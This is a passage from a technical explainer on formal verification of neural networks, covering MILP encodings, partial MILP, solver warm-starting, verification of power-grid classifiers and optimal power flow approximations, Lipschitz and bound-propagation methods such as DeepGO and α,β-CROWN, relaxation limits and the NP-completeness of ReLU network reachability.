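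They measured the effect of each choice by removing it. The test network classified handwritten digits with 4,804 ReLUs, and every pixel could change by up to 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. The full method averaged 3.5 seconds per image. Going straight to linear programs raised this to 7.8 seconds. Computing the limits over all possible images raised it to 58 seconds, not counting an hour of preparation. Using symmetric limits raised it to about 4,600 seconds, nearly all of it spent computing neuron limits.

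The number of unstable neurons predicted the running time better than the size of the network. These are averages per image from the same study:

| Digit classifier | ReLUs | Unstable ReLUs | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional, trained to be provably robust | 4,804 | 121 | 3.5 |
| Same design, trained on adversarial examples | 4,804 | 546 | 135.7 |
| Larger convolutional, trained to be provably robust | 48,064 | 312 | 46.3 |
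| One hidden layer, trained to be provably robust | 500 | 298 | 312.4 |

The last two rows have similar numbers of unstable neurons but very different times. For the larger network, the limits alone ruled out about seven of the nine wrong digits before the search began, while for the smaller one they ruled out none.

In 2017, MIPVerify was two to three orders of magnitude faster than Reluplex, although Tjeng and colleagues took the Reluplex times from another paper, so hardware may account for part of the difference. For the first network in the table, MIPVerify found a misclassified image within the permitted change for 4.38 per cent of the test images and proved the network robust on all the rest. A strong gradient-based attack had found misclassified images for only 4.11 per cent.

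Their largest network, with 107,496 ReLUs, classified colour photographs, and the solver reached its 1,200-second limit on only 0.31 per cent of the images. This is weaker evidence that the solver can handle large networks than it seems, because training had made the network easy to verify. The network also misclassified 73 per cent of the undisturbed images.

### Making only a few neurons exact

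A full MILP can fail to settle robustness even for a small network. Liao, Genest and colleagues (2025), in *Solution-aware vs global ReLU selection*, applied one to a digit classifier with five layers of 100 ReLUs, trained without verification in mind. With a limit of 10,000 seconds per image, the solver proved 40 per cent of the images robust, and known attacks showed that another 10 per cent were not. The other half remained undecided.

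Their alternative is partial MILP, in which a is binary for a chosen few neurons and can take any value between 0 and 1 for the others. The resulting bound is valid but may be too loose to decide the question. The program works forward through the layers, solving small MILPs to find each neuron's lower and upper limits, which it then uses in the next layer. On the five-layer network, it treats a as binary for at least 48 neurons in each calculation for the second layer, 21 for the third and 14 for the output.

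The method depends on choosing the right neurons. Liao and colleagues first solve the relaxation, then score each neuron by the difference between its relaxed output and its true ReLU value, weighted by its effect on the target. In the relaxed solution of the small network, both neurons have z = 1 and h = 1.5, so both score 0.5. They prove that making one neuron binary never improves the bound by more than that neuron's score. The improvement can be smaller, and in the small network the bound stays at 3 until both neurons are binary. On an image classifier with 16,634 ReLUs, four neurons chosen this way gave bounds as tight as 24 chosen by an earlier rule.

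In the main comparison, α,β-CROWN ran for 10 or 30 seconds per image, and partial MILP was then used on the images still undecided. The table gives the share of the first 100 test images left undecided and the average time per image.

| Network | ReLUs | α,β-CROWN alone, 2,000-second limit | With partial MILP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, 5 layers of 100 | 500 | 50% (1,026 s) | 13% (46 s) |
| Digits, 5 layers of 200 | 1,000 | 46% (930 s) | 8% (71 s) |
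| Digits, 8 layers of 100 | 800 | 58% (1,163 s) | 15% (61 s) |
| Digits, 8 layers of 200 | 1,600 | 54% (1,083 s) | 8% (78 s) |
| Digits, 6 layers of 500 | 3,000 | 50% (1,002 s) | 10% (402 s) |
| Colour photographs | 16,634 | 20% (373 s) | 11% (417 s) |

Liao and colleagues picked these networks because they are hard for branch and bound. On the 107,496-ReLU network from 2017, α,β-CROWN decided every image in an average of 2 seconds, leaving none for partial MILP to resolve. An older variant of α,β-CROWN, which uses a full MILP to compute the limits of the first neurons, left 13 per cent of images undecided on the smallest network, the same as partial MILP, but took twice as long. On small networks, most of the gain therefore seems to come from exact limits in the early layers, however the solver obtains them. The selective choice starts to matter in deeper and wider networks, where the older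 variant left up to twice as many images undecided or could not run at all.

### Starting from an earlier search

A MILP solver can warm-start by reusing an earlier search, much as an SMT solver keeps its learned clauses. Each case in a finished search has a bound that depends linearly on the constants on the right-hand side of the constraints. If only these constants change, the same formula gives a valid bound for the new problem. Changing the size of the permitted disturbance changes the constants that limit the inputs, so much of the old search remains usable. The neuron limits l and u are less convenient because they multiply a, so recomputing them also changes the coefficients.

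Bosman, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Solver-Level Warmstarting for Neural Network Verification*, tested this on three small digit classifiers and ten images, using the open-source solver SYMPHONY with a one-hour limit per query. When both the old and the new query were provable and differed only in the size of the disturbance, the average time fell from 538 to 16 seconds on the first network, from 730 to 83 on the second and from 503 to 21 on the third. Starting from a proved query also let SYMPHONY solve all 170 selected queries that had previously timed out.

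Warm-starting slowed the solver when both queries had counterexamples. The average time rose from 142 to 731 seconds, and 116 of 120 queries took longer. A solver that needs only one counterexample may be faster if it starts a new search instead of rebuilding an old search tree.

Bosman and colleagues also reused searches across different images and even different networks. Reuse across images cut average times by 82 to 96 per cent. Reuse across networks cut them by 64 per cent, but 43 of the 133 queries took longer. Changing the image or network alters the coefficients, so the old bounds and cutting planes may not hold for the new problem. A solver can keep the order in which it split the neurons, but it has to recompute the bounds, or it could discard a case that contains a real violation. All these gains are relative to a solver that Bosman and colleagues do not consider state of the art.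 It is an open question whether they would carry over to a verifier such as α,β-CROWN, which has tighter bounds and so less search to save.

### Power grids and their linear model

A power grid consists of buses, which are connection points for generators and consumers, and the lines between them. Operators need to know whether a given pattern of generation and demand is secure. This usually means "N-1 security", where no line or generator exceeds its limits even after any single component fails. Operators also solve the optimal power flow problem, finding the cheapest generator outputs that meet demand within all limits. Neural networks can approximate both calculations much faster. Venzke and Chatzivasileiadis (2019), in *Verification of Neural Network Behaviour*, measured 0.22 seconds for a conventional security check and 0.00007 seconds for a neural network. The hazard is that the neural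 network labels an insecure state as safe, or proposes generator outputs that overload a line.

Grids suit MILP because engineers already use a linear model of them. If a line loses no energy and has reactance X, the power that flows along it is

P = V1·V2·sin(θ1 − θ2)/X,

where V1 and V2 are the voltages at its two ends, as multiples of their nominal value, and θ1 and θ2 are the phase angles. The "DC" approximation sets both voltages to 1 and replaces the sine with the angle itself, so that P = (θ1 − θ2)/X. Despite its name, it describes an alternating-current grid. Its equations are linear and can go into the same model as the network's ReLUs. SMT solvers accept linear equations too, but a MILP solver can also find the most extreme value that satisfies all of them.

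### What a proof about a grid classifier covers

Venzke and Chatzivasileiadis began with a nine-bus grid that had three generators, a wind farm of up to 300 megawatts and a load that varied between 0 and 200 megawatts. Their classifier had three layers of 50 ReLUs and took four inputs: the variable load, the wind power and the outputs of two of the generators. It labelled 98.3 per cent of the test cases correctly. They also trained a sparse version, with 80 per cent of its weights set to zero, which was 97.8 per cent accurate.

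One of their MILPs computed the largest amount of wind power at which the classifier would still label some state of the grid as safe. The correct answer is 92.5 per cent of the wind farm's capacity, or 277.5 megawatts. The original classifier gave 97.4 per cent and the sparse one 99.1. But in the states that the solver had found, there was no other generation and the variable load was zero, so the third generator would have had to absorb the surplus wind power, which it cannot do. That generator is not an input to the classifier, because it always supplies whatever the others leave uncovered. Venzke and Chatzivasileiadis therefore added one linear constraint to the model:

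minimum of generator 1 ≤ total load − generator 2 − generator 3 − wind ≤ maximum of generator 1.

With this constraint, the answers became 90.3 and 89.0 per cent. The classifier had not changed, but the solver could no longer choose inputs that cannot occur on the grid.

A second MILP computed the largest region around zero load and generation in which the classifier labels every state "safe". For the sparse classifier, this region was slightly larger than the actual safe region, which Venzke and Chatzivasileiadis estimated by sampling. The proof that the classifier labels the whole region "safe" was correct, but the region included states in which the grid is not secure. A MILP that contains only the classifier and the power balance cannot prove that the classifier's labels are correct.

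They dealt with this by checking the solver's findings against a conventional calculation. For each test case, the solver looked for a small change in the inputs that flips the label. Some flips are correct because the change takes the grid across the security boundary, and the rest are errors. Adding 1,152 such errors from the training data to the nine-bus training set and retraining raised the sparse classifier's test accuracy from 97.8 to 99.5 per cent.

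Size was already a problem with a classifier trained for a 162-bus grid, which had 17 inputs and four layers of 100 ReLUs. The solver had to find how far generation must rise from zero before the classifier labels any state as safe. It found no answer for the original version within 50 minutes, but it did solve the sparse version, which was still more than 99 per cent accurate. The true value is 66.2 per cent of the input range. The classifier's value was 65.2 per cent when the model included the power balance and 59.4 per cent when it did not.

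Their guarantees assume that the solver has closed the optimality gap. An operator who needs an answer sooner could instead use the solver's bound, which is valid throughout the solve (apart from rounding errors).

### The worst violation in optimal power flow

For a neural network that proposes generator outputs, the size of a violation matters more than whether one exists. A learned approximation will nearly always break some limit slightly, and an operator may be able to correct an overload of 1 per cent but not one of 30. *Learning Optimal Power Flow* (Venzke, Qu and colleagues, 2020) used MILPs to compute three worst cases over a whole range of demand: the largest constraint violation, the largest distance between the network's proposal and the optimal one, and the largest excess cost.

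The last two need the model to include the true optimum, which changes with demand. In a linear power-flow problem, the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) conditions, a set of equations and inequalities, identify the optimum. Most of them are linear. The others require that each limit either is reached exactly or has no influence on the cost. A binary variable can encode this choice, just as it encodes the two phases of a ReLU.

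On grids of up to 300 buses, the proven worst cases were up to ten times as large as the worst that conventional methods had found. Because the solver closed the optimality gap, this difference measures how much the tests missed. If the solver had stopped early, the difference could have been due only to a loose bound. The worst cases lay at the edges of the demand range used for training, so Venzke and colleagues reduced them by training the network on a wider range than the one it had to work in.

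Another remedy is to change the training objective. *Physics-Informed Neural Networks for Minimising Worst-Case Violations in DC Optimal Power Flow* (2021) tested this on grids with 39, 118 and 162 buses. Adding a penalty for exceeding generator limits cut the worst violation of those limits by at least 25 per cent. Also penalising departures from the KKT conditions reduced it further on the two smaller grids, but made little difference on the largest. Some violations remained, and measuring the reductions required a MILP, because average accuracy is a poor guide to the worst case.

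### Where the physics stops being linear

The DC approximation leaves out voltage changes, losses and reactive power, the power that moves back and forth between source and load without doing any work. On a line without losses, with voltages between 0.95 and 1.05 times their nominal value and an angle difference of up to 30 degrees, the true flow can be anywhere from 86 to 110 per cent of the DC value for the same angles. A proof that the DC flow stays within 95 per cent of a line's limit therefore doesn't rule out an overload.

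The full power flow equations contain products of voltages and sines and cosines of angles, which a MILP cannot contain. It can instead enclose these nonlinear terms between straight lines, with a binary variable for each piece of the curve. The lines must enclose the curve because a close approximation could exclude the real flow, and the proof would then not cover it. Using more pieces tightens the enclosure but makes the search longer.

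Venzke and Chatzivasileiadis avoided the problem in their alternating-current examples by using the full equations only to label the training data, so the MILP contained the classifier but none of the physics. This keeps the MILP manageable for the solver, but the proof's value then depends on how well the classifier has learned the labels. On a 162-bus grid with uncertain generation and demand, the classifier was 90.5 per cent accurate. Of the 3,757 test cases it labelled safe, 609 (about one in six) were not, so a proof that the label stays "safe" throughout a region is weak evidence that the grid is safe there.

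Another approach is to move the physics into the network file. *GPU-Accelerated Verification of Machine Learning Models for Power Systems* (2023) describes how to rewrite verification problems that include grid equations into the standard form that modern verifiers accept. The ml4acopf benchmark in the yearly verification competition is built in a similar way. Kaulen and colleagues describe each file as joining a ReLU network, which predicts a solution to the alternating-current optimal power flow problem, to a second part that uses sines, cosines, squares and sigmoids to calculate how far that prediction violates the constraints. The files have 4,000 to 680,000 parameters and 22 to 402 inputs, which are the active and reactive loads.

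The verifier has to show that four kinds of violation stay within a tolerance:

- power balance: the power entering and leaving each bus must match
- thermal limits: no line may carry more power than its rating allows
- generation limits: each generator must stay within its range of active and reactive power
- voltage limits: the voltage at each bus must stay within its range

Because of the second part, the big-M encoding is not enough, and a tool must also bound curved functions. Four of the seven tools in the 2025 competition attempted the benchmark, including SobolBox, whose "unsatisfiable" verdicts are not proofs. Each query starts from a pattern of demand with a known valid solution and allows small changes around it. The benchmark's designers chose the size of the changes and the tolerances so that a simple gradient search finds no violation, leaving the verifiers with cases that testing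 cannot easily settle. They also note that the changes do not exactly follow physical laws, so a violation may involve a pattern of demand that would never occur on a real grid.

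## Global optimisation: bounding the output everywhere and splitting where the bound is too loose

Global optimisation finds the largest or smallest value of a function over a region and proves that no point in the region does better. A MILP solver does this for piecewise linear functions. Other global methods only need a way to compute, for any box of inputs, a number that the output cannot exceed.

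### Two bounds on the worst case

Suppose the worst case is the largest output. Like a MILP solver, the search keeps a lower number, the highest output found so far, and an upper number, a proven limit. It then repeats four steps:

1. Pick a box of inputs whose upper bound is still too high.
2. Split the box into smaller ones.
3. Compute an upper bound for each part and run the network on at least one input from it.
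4. Discard every part whose upper bound is below the best output found, because the maximum cannot lie there.

The search ends when the upper and lower bounds on the optimum differ by less than a chosen tolerance, or sooner if they show whether the hazard is reachable.

Sampling and local search, such as following the gradient uphill from a starting point, give only a lower bound on the maximum. Both are useful inside a global search because a tighter lower bound lets it discard more boxes.

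SobolBox, the sampling tool from the yearly verification competition, shows why a proven upper bound matters. It looks for the same maximum but never computes such a bound, so by this definition it does not perform global optimisation. In the 2025 competition, Kaulen and colleagues counted 55 incorrect results or missing counterexamples for SobolBox when a counterexample had to violate the property exactly. When they accepted counterexamples within a tolerance of 0.000001, the count rose to 437, and SobolBox's credited "unsatisfiable" verdicts fell from 1,122 to 740. The additional 382 cases are weaker evidence of error, since an output that misses the threshold by less than the tolerance doesn't strictly violate the property. But the same change affected at most 19 verdicts of any other tool.

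### Limits on how fast the output can change

One way to get an upper bound is to know how steep the function can be. A function f has Lipschitz constant K if

|f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ K · (distance between x and x′)

for every pair of inputs. Here the distance is the largest difference in any single input, known as the maximum norm. A single evaluation at the centre of a box then bounds the output over the whole box, because no point in it is further from the centre than half the longest side.

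In the small network, y = ReLU(x1 + x2) + ReLU(x1 − x2). If both neurons are active, y = 2·x1, and if only one is active, y is x1 + x2 or x1 − x2. Changing each input by at most d therefore changes y by at most 2d, so K = 2. At the centre of the square, y = 0, and moving to any other point in the square changes each input by at most 1. Evaluating the network once, at the centre, is therefore enough to prove that y is at most 2, which is the exact maximum.

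This works so well only because K is exact, and the exact constant of a large network is hard to find. The usual substitute is the product of the constants of the individual layers. In the small network, the first layer can double a change in the inputs, the ReLUs cannot enlarge it, and the output layer can double it again, which gives K = 4. This estimate is too high because z1 and z2 cannot both change by 2d. If x1 and x2 both increase by d, z1 changes by 2d but z2 stays the same. Each additional layer can add a similar overestimate.

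With K = 4, the evaluation at the centre gives only the bound y ≤ 4. The search therefore splits the square into four equal squares, evaluates the centre of each, and continues with the squares it cannot discard.

| Distance from centre to edge | Squares evaluated | Highest bound | Squares kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 4 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| 0.25 | 8 | 2.5 | 4 |
| 0.125 | 16 | 2.25 | 0 |

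After 29 evaluations, no square can contain the hazard. A uniform grid of the smallest squares would have needed 64 evaluations. The 29 evaluations prove that y ≤ 2.25, and more splitting would bring the bound closer to 2 without reaching it.

Ruan, Huang and Kwiatkowska built their tool DeepGO, described in *Reachability Analysis of Deep Neural Networks with Provable Guarantees*, on a more economical version of this search. It handles one input at a time. If f is known at two points a and b, its value between them cannot exceed

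(f(a) + f(b))/2 + K(b − a)/2.

This is the height at which two lines of slope K meet, one rising from a and the other from b. With several evaluated points, the lines form a sawtooth above the function, and DeepGO next evaluates the function under the highest peak. For the small network along the line x2 = 0, with K = 4, the ends give y = 0 and y = 2, so the first peak has a height of 5, at x1 = 0.25. Evaluating the network there gives 0.5, and both new peaks have a height of 2.75. Two more evaluations, one under each peak, lower the bound to about 2.19, which proves, after five evaluations in total, that the hazard is out of reach on this line.

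For two inputs, DeepGO runs an outer search over x1, in which each evaluation is a complete inner search over x2. Each further input adds its level's error to the total and multiplies the number of evaluations. If each level needed ten evaluations, eight inputs would take 100 million, and a 28-by-28-pixel digit image would take 10^784. DeepGO reduces this number by working on all the one-dimensional searches together and picking the most promising one each time, but the running time still depends mainly on the number of inputs.

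The number of neurons matters much less, because a larger network only slows each evaluation and perhaps raises K. On a two-input network with six layers and 250 neurons, DeepGO took 15.1 seconds. Sherlock, which combines MILP with local search, took almost ten minutes, and Reluplex timed out. Ruan and colleagues ran DeepGO on a laptop and copied the other times from a paper that had used a more powerful machine, so DeepGO had no hardware advantage.

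DeepGO also handled image classifiers with up to 19 layers, but only eight pixels of each image could vary. In one example, the network's confidence that the image showed a zero stayed between 74.36 and 99.98 per cent whatever values those pixels took, so changing them could not alter the classification. For another network and image, changing eight pixels could reduce the confidence in the correct digit to 1.8 per cent.

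One of DeepGO's refinements weakens its guarantee. To speed up the search, Ruan and colleagues re-estimate K as the steepest slope between neighbouring samples, multiplied by a factor slightly above 1. They justify this in the limit of infinitely many samples, but the search stops after finitely many. A Lipschitz bound is a proof only if K is itself proven, as the layer product is, and this estimate can be too low. Suppose the search looks for the smallest y in the small network along the line x1 = −0.5. The output is 0.5 at both ends, x2 = −1 and x2 = 1, so the estimated slope is zero and the search would report a minimum of 0.5, although y is 0 in the middle.

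### Passing bounds through the layers

Bound propagation computes an upper bound on the output from the network's weights instead of from samples. Its simplest form, interval arithmetic, gives y ≤ 4 for the small network. This bound is too high because z1 = 2 requires x2 = 1 and z2 = 2 requires x2 = −1, so z1 and z2 cannot both equal 2. Interval arithmetic does not account for this conflict because it bounds each neuron separately.

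Linear bound propagation keeps some of the connections that intervals miss by expressing the bounds as formulas in the inputs. CROWN, the best-known method of this kind, encloses each unstable neuron between two straight lines. The upper line is the sloping top of the triangle that MILP solvers use, and the lower line is h = αz, where α can be any number from 0 to 1. CROWN then works backwards from the output. In the small network, it replaces h1 and h2 with their upper lines, and then z1 and z2 with their formulas. The x2 terms cancel in this last step, leaving y ≤ x1 + 2. This gives the same upper bound of 3 as the MILP relaxation, without solving a linear program.

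If a neuron has a negative weight, an upper bound on the output uses that neuron's lower line, so the choice of α affects the bound. Suppose the output were h1 − h2, whose true maximum is 2. With α = 1, the upper bound is −x1/2 + 3·x2/2 + 1, which can reach 3. With α = 0, it is (x1 + x2)/2 + 1, which can reach only 2. CROWN picks α by a simple rule. Its successor, α-CROWN, improves α by gradient steps, as training does with a network's weights. Every α between 0 and 1 gives a valid bound, so the verifier can stop adjusting at any time without losing soundness.

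Each neuron's lines depend on its own limits l and u. In deeper networks, the verifier gets these limits by treating each neuron in turn as if it were the output. LeCates and Wu (2026), in *The Luna Bound Propagator for Formal Analysis of Neural Networks*, describe how their program saves work by first running intervals through the whole network, then computing linear bounds only where they could improve on the intervals. They also found that the α-CROWN algorithm leaves several such decisions open and that these affect both speed and tightness. Two correct programs can therefore report different valid bounds for the same network.

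Linear bound propagation suits graphics processors because it consists mostly of matrix multiplications. According to Li and colleagues, one pass takes about as much computation as a gradient, and α,β-CROWN can bound tens of thousands of boxes at once. This speed matters more than the tightness of any single bound, because when a bound is too loose, the verifier can quickly split the box and bound the smaller boxes.

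### Splitting inputs, splitting neurons and clipping

α,β-CROWN starts with a gradient-based search for a counterexample. If it finds none, it computes one bound for the whole input region, and only if that fails does it begin to split. When it splits the input region, it has to choose which input to cut in half. A common rule multiplies the size of each input's coefficient in the linear bound by the width of its range, and picks the largest product. The first bound for the small network is y ≤ x1 + 2, in which x2 does not appear, so the rule picks x1. The table shows the search for the hazard y ≥ 2.5, with x2 between −1 and 1 throughout.

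| Range of x1 | Upper bound on y | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| −1 to 1 | 3 | Split at 0 |
| −1 to 0 | 1.33 | Discard |
| 0 to 1 | 2.67 | Split at 0.5 |
| 0 to 0.5 | 1.8 | Discard |
| 0.5 to 1 | 2.4 | Discard |

The bounds tighten because z1 and z2 have narrower ranges in each smaller box, which flattens the triangles. The proof requires five bound calculations, compared with 29 evaluations for the Lipschitz search with K = 4, though each bound calculation takes more computation than an evaluation.

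Clipping shortens the search further. The first bound, y ≤ x1 + 2, has a maximum of 3, but it also shows that y can reach 2.5 only if x1 is at least 0.5. The verifier can therefore cut away three quarters of the square before splitting it. The bound for the remaining quarter is 2.4, so the proof takes two calculations instead of five. *Clip-and-Verify* (2025) added this technique to α,β-CROWN, which uses it to shrink the input region and to tighten the limits on neurons inside the network. The tool's developers reported in the 2025 competition that clipping can cut both the number of subproblems and the running time by more than half when verifying the stability of neural network controllers.

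Splitting the inputs works well if there are few of them. For an image with thousands of pixels, halving the range of one pixel barely changes the bound, so verifiers usually split neurons instead, as SMT and MILP solvers do. Each split adds a condition, such as z1 ≤ 0 for an inactive neuron, which ordinary bound propagation cannot use because it works with boxes. β-CROWN adds a multiple of this condition to the bound. For example, if a later neuron receives x1 + x2 + 1, its input can reach 3 over the whole square. But when neuron 1 is inactive, −(x1 + x2) is never negative, so adding β times this quantity, for any β ≥ 0, can only raise the formula's value and leaves the upper bound valid. With β = 1, x1 and x2 cancel and the upper bound falls to 1. The verifier adjusts β by gradient steps, as it does α. It can also give each cutting plane its own multiplier, which provides some of the benefits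 of a MILP solver without solving linear programs.

Splitting neurons can prove some properties that splitting inputs cannot. In a ReLU network, splitting neurons leaves finitely many cases, and the network is linear in each once every phase is fixed. Splitting inputs may go on forever if the property holds with no margin. If the hazard in the small network were y > 2, the box at the corner x1 = x2 = 1 would leave neuron 2 unstable and the bound slightly above 2, however small the box became. Splitting neurons gives a bound of exactly 2, which proves the property.

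Splitting a neuron removes only that neuron's error, and a network may have thousands of unstable neurons. *Counterexample Guided Branching via Directional Relaxation Analysis in Complete Neural Network Verification* (2026) therefore argues that the rule for choosing the next neuron to split determines how far such a verifier can scale. Better rules consider a neuron's influence on the bound as well as the area of its triangle, −l·u/2, because a neuron with a large triangle may hardly affect the output.

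### Enclosing curved functions

A sigmoid or a sine is not made of finitely many straight pieces, so a solver encloses its graph in a convex region. The tightest upper boundary is the concave envelope, the lowest curve that never bends upwards and lies on or above the function. The tightest lower boundary is the convex envelope, the highest curve that never bends downwards and lies on or below the function.

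The function tanh is S-shaped and rises from −1 to 1. For inputs z between −2 and 2, its concave envelope is a straight line from the left end of the curve to the point where it touches the curve again, at about z = 0.77, and follows the curve from there. At z = 0, where tanh is 0, the envelope gives an upper bound of about 0.20, while an interval gives 0.96. If the solver splits the range at zero, the envelope on the right half is the curve itself, so the upper bound there is exact.

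Products need envelopes too, because they appear in the equations of most plants. If v lies between a and b, and w between c and d, then (v − a)(w − c) cannot be negative. Multiplying this out gives a linear lower limit on the product v·w, and the other three pairs of limits give similar inequalities:

- v·w ≥ c·v + a·w − a·c
- v·w ≥ d·v + b·w − b·d
- v·w ≤ c·v + b·w − b·c
- v·w ≤ d·v + a·w − a·d

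These bounds are called McCormick envelopes. For the product of two grid voltages, each between 0.95 and 1.05 times its nominal value, they are never more than 0.0025 away from the true product. Halving both ranges reduces this maximum error to a quarter.

Spatial branch and bound combines such envelopes with splitting the ranges of continuous variables. Schweidtmann and Mitsos used it for engineering design problems in which tanh networks replace computationally demanding simulations. Their solver splits only the design variables and passes the envelopes through the network, so adding neurons does not add dimensions to the search. Giving every neuron its own variable would make each relaxation easier to write down but leave the solver with far more variables. The envelopes of a curve become exact only as the ranges shrink to zero, so the search finds the maximum only to within a tolerance.

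α,β-CROWN uses straight lines instead of curved envelopes, for example tangents and chords for a sine, and combines McCormick's inequalities into a single line above and a single line below. Its bounds can be looser than those of a solver that uses the full envelopes, but it can compute far more of them. It also has a version of dReal's programming interface, so engineers who wrote a problem for that SMT solver can run it on α,β-CROWN by changing one line of code.

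### The limit on treating neurons one at a time

Research on linear bounds initially concentrated on drawing better lines around each neuron. A method that relaxes each neuron separately, using only its input z, cannot give a tighter bound than the triangles. In *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks*, Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019) proved that a seemingly different family of methods, which look for multipliers of the network's equations instead of drawing lines, has the same best possible bound.

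This limit is 3 in the small network because the MILP solver's first relaxed solution lies inside both triangles, where no choice of lines can exclude it.

Salman and colleagues then spent more than 22 CPU-years computing the best possible relaxation bound for a range of image classifiers. They wanted to find the smallest change to an image that alters its classification. A verifier proves that no change below some size can do this, while an attack finds a change that does, so the size of the smallest such change lies between the two. The best possible bound was only slightly better than that of an existing method that needs far less computation. The smallest changes found by the attack were still 1.5 to 5 times as large as the size proved safe. A weak attack could explain this gap, but where they also had exact answers from a MILP solver, the best relaxation still did not come much closer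 to them.

The limit applies only when the neuron bounds l and u are fixed. Branch and bound overcomes it by splitting, which changes l and u but creates more cases to check. Other methods can overcome it before any splitting.

The most direct way is to bound several neurons together. In the small network, h1 + h2 is never more than x1 + 1, whereas the two triangles give a bound of x1 + 2. The joint inequality immediately proves that y ≤ 2. However, the number of possible groups of neurons grows very quickly, and deriving a good inequality for each takes time. *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation* (Shmuel and Katz, 2026) therefore computes joint bounds for only a few neurons. It picks them using the rules other verifiers use to decide where to split, because both tasks need the neurons whose separate bounds are too loose. Partial MILP similarly makes only a few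 binary variables exact. Added to Marabou, the method solved 49 per cent more queries than Marabou alone and reduced the running time by 17 per cent. The tests used fully connected digit classifiers and included other bound-tightening methods in Marabou, but did not compare the method with α,β-CROWN.

Considering one neuron at a time can also be enough if the inequality uses the neuron's separate inputs, not just their sum. For example, the cutting plane h1 ≤ 1 + x2, which a MILP solver can add to the small network, uses x2 directly. *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (2020) built a fast bound-propagation method on such inequalities. In its experiments, the method proved more than the best possible triangle relaxation could.

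Semidefinite relaxations are a third approach. The ReLU satisfies h ≥ 0, h ≥ z and h(h − z) = 0, and the last condition contains products. The relaxation replaces every product of two neurons' values with a new variable and requires the matrix of these variables to be positive semidefinite, as any matrix of the actual products would be. This constrains all the neurons jointly, and Salman and colleagues note that their limit does not apply to it. However, the matrix becomes very large because it has a row and a column for every neuron. Salman and colleagues also could not see how to extend the approach to some other common operations, such as taking the maximum of several values.

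### SMT and MILP solvers as branch and bound

In *A Unified View of Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification*, Bunel, Turkaslan and colleagues (2017) showed that SMT solvers, MILP solvers and relaxations, which had seemed to be separate approaches to verification, were versions of one procedure. They first turned every property into a question about the sign of a single number. For the small network, that number is 2.5 − y, and the property holds if its minimum is positive. If a property combines several conditions with "and" or "or", extra layers at the end of the network can reduce them to one number.

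Any branch-and-bound method for this problem needs a way to bound a case, a way to split it, and a way to look for a counterexample. The table compares these choices for five methods, including Planet, a tool Ehlers built in 2017. The second column gives the first bound on y for the small network.

| Method | Bound | Split | Search for a counterexample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reluplex | Each h between max(0, z) and u (4) | Neurons that need repeated repairs | Repairs the current values |
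| Planet | Triangles (3) | Neurons, in no particular order | Only once every phase is fixed |
| MILP solver | Triangles, often with cutting planes (3 or less) | Binary variables | Runs inputs from the relaxation through the network |
| DeepGO | Lipschitz constant (4 with the layer product) | Inputs | Evaluates points during the search |
| α,β-CROWN | Optimised lines (3) | Inputs or neurons | Gradient-based search |

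Seen this way, Reluplex has a weakness that is hard to see when it is described as an SMT solver. Its relaxation leaves out the sloping side of the triangle, so it permits h = u even when z is far below u. Planet's bounds are tighter, but it has no rule for choosing the next neuron and cannot stop early when a counterexample is easy to find. Bunel and colleagues combined the best parts of existing tools in a new one and reported a speed-up of about two orders of magnitude over earlier methods.

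Their scheme leaves out one important feature of SMT solvers, learning from failed cases, which Bunel and colleagues mention only as additional pruning.

Input splitting remained impractical for images. *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (Bunel, Lu and colleagues, 2019) extended the branch-and-bound family with a strategy for splitting ReLUs. This strategy handled convolutional networks with many inputs on which earlier methods had often failed.

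## How large a network can be verified

The exact methods described so far may fail to finish because the problem is inherently hard or because current programs are too slow for the network being checked. A proof can also be impossible, however much computing time is available, because nobody can write the hazard as a condition on the network's inputs and outputs.

### A logical puzzle inside a ReLU network

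Katz and colleagues argued in 2017 that verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems where anyone can check a "yes" quickly given the right evidence. An NP-complete problem is in NP, and a fast method for solving it would give a fast method for every other problem in NP. Nobody has found such a method in more than fifty years, and most computer scientists believe none exists.

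The proof turns a logical formula into a network. In this example, the variables a and b are each 1 for true or 0 for false. The formula requires all four clauses in the table to be true. Each clause becomes a ReLU that outputs 0 if the clause is true and 1 if it is false.

| Clause | Neuron |
|---|---|
| a or b | ReLU(1 − a − b) |
| not a, or b | ReLU(a − b) |
| a, or not b | ReLU(b − a) |
| not a, or not b | ReLU(a + b − 1) |

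The network's first output, y1, is 1 minus the sum of these neurons, so for true-or-false inputs y1 reaches 1 only if every clause is true. No choice of a and b achieves this, because each of the four choices makes one clause false. For example, if a is true and b is false, the second clause is false.

However, a network's inputs can also take values between 0 and 1. At a = b = 1/2, all four neurons output 0, so y1 = 1 even though the formula has no solution. A second output, y2, is used to exclude such inputs. For each variable x, it adds the term ReLU(x) − 2·ReLU(x − 1/2), which is 0 at x = 0 and x = 1 and positive everywhere between. The solver searches for an input with y1 ≥ 1 and y2 ≤ 0. Such an input exists exactly when the formula has a solution, so a verifier that was fast on every network could also quickly determine whether any logical formula has a solution.

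NP-completeness also requires that a "yes" answer be easy to check. Anyone who claims that a hazard is reachable can list the phase of every neuron, and linear programming then quickly checks whether some input produces those phases and the hazard. *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks* (Sälzer and Lange, 2021) repairs flaws in both halves of the original proof and shows that the problem remains NP-complete for networks with a single hidden layer, like the one above.

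The theorem implies that no method is likely to be fast on every network, but it doesn't show that any particular trained network is hard to verify, or set a maximum size. The proof uses networks built to encode puzzles, which training does not do. Satisfiability of logical formulas is also NP-complete, yet SAT solvers routinely handle industrial formulas with very many variables. The theorem also implies that a property that fails always has a short counterexample, but nobody knows how to write a short proof for every property that holds.

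The yearly verification competition includes a benchmark called SAT ReLU, built from 100 random formulas with up to 100 variables each. Its designer knows in advance which formulas have solutions, so the benchmark can reveal faulty verifiers as well as slow ones.

### How the competition measures verifiers

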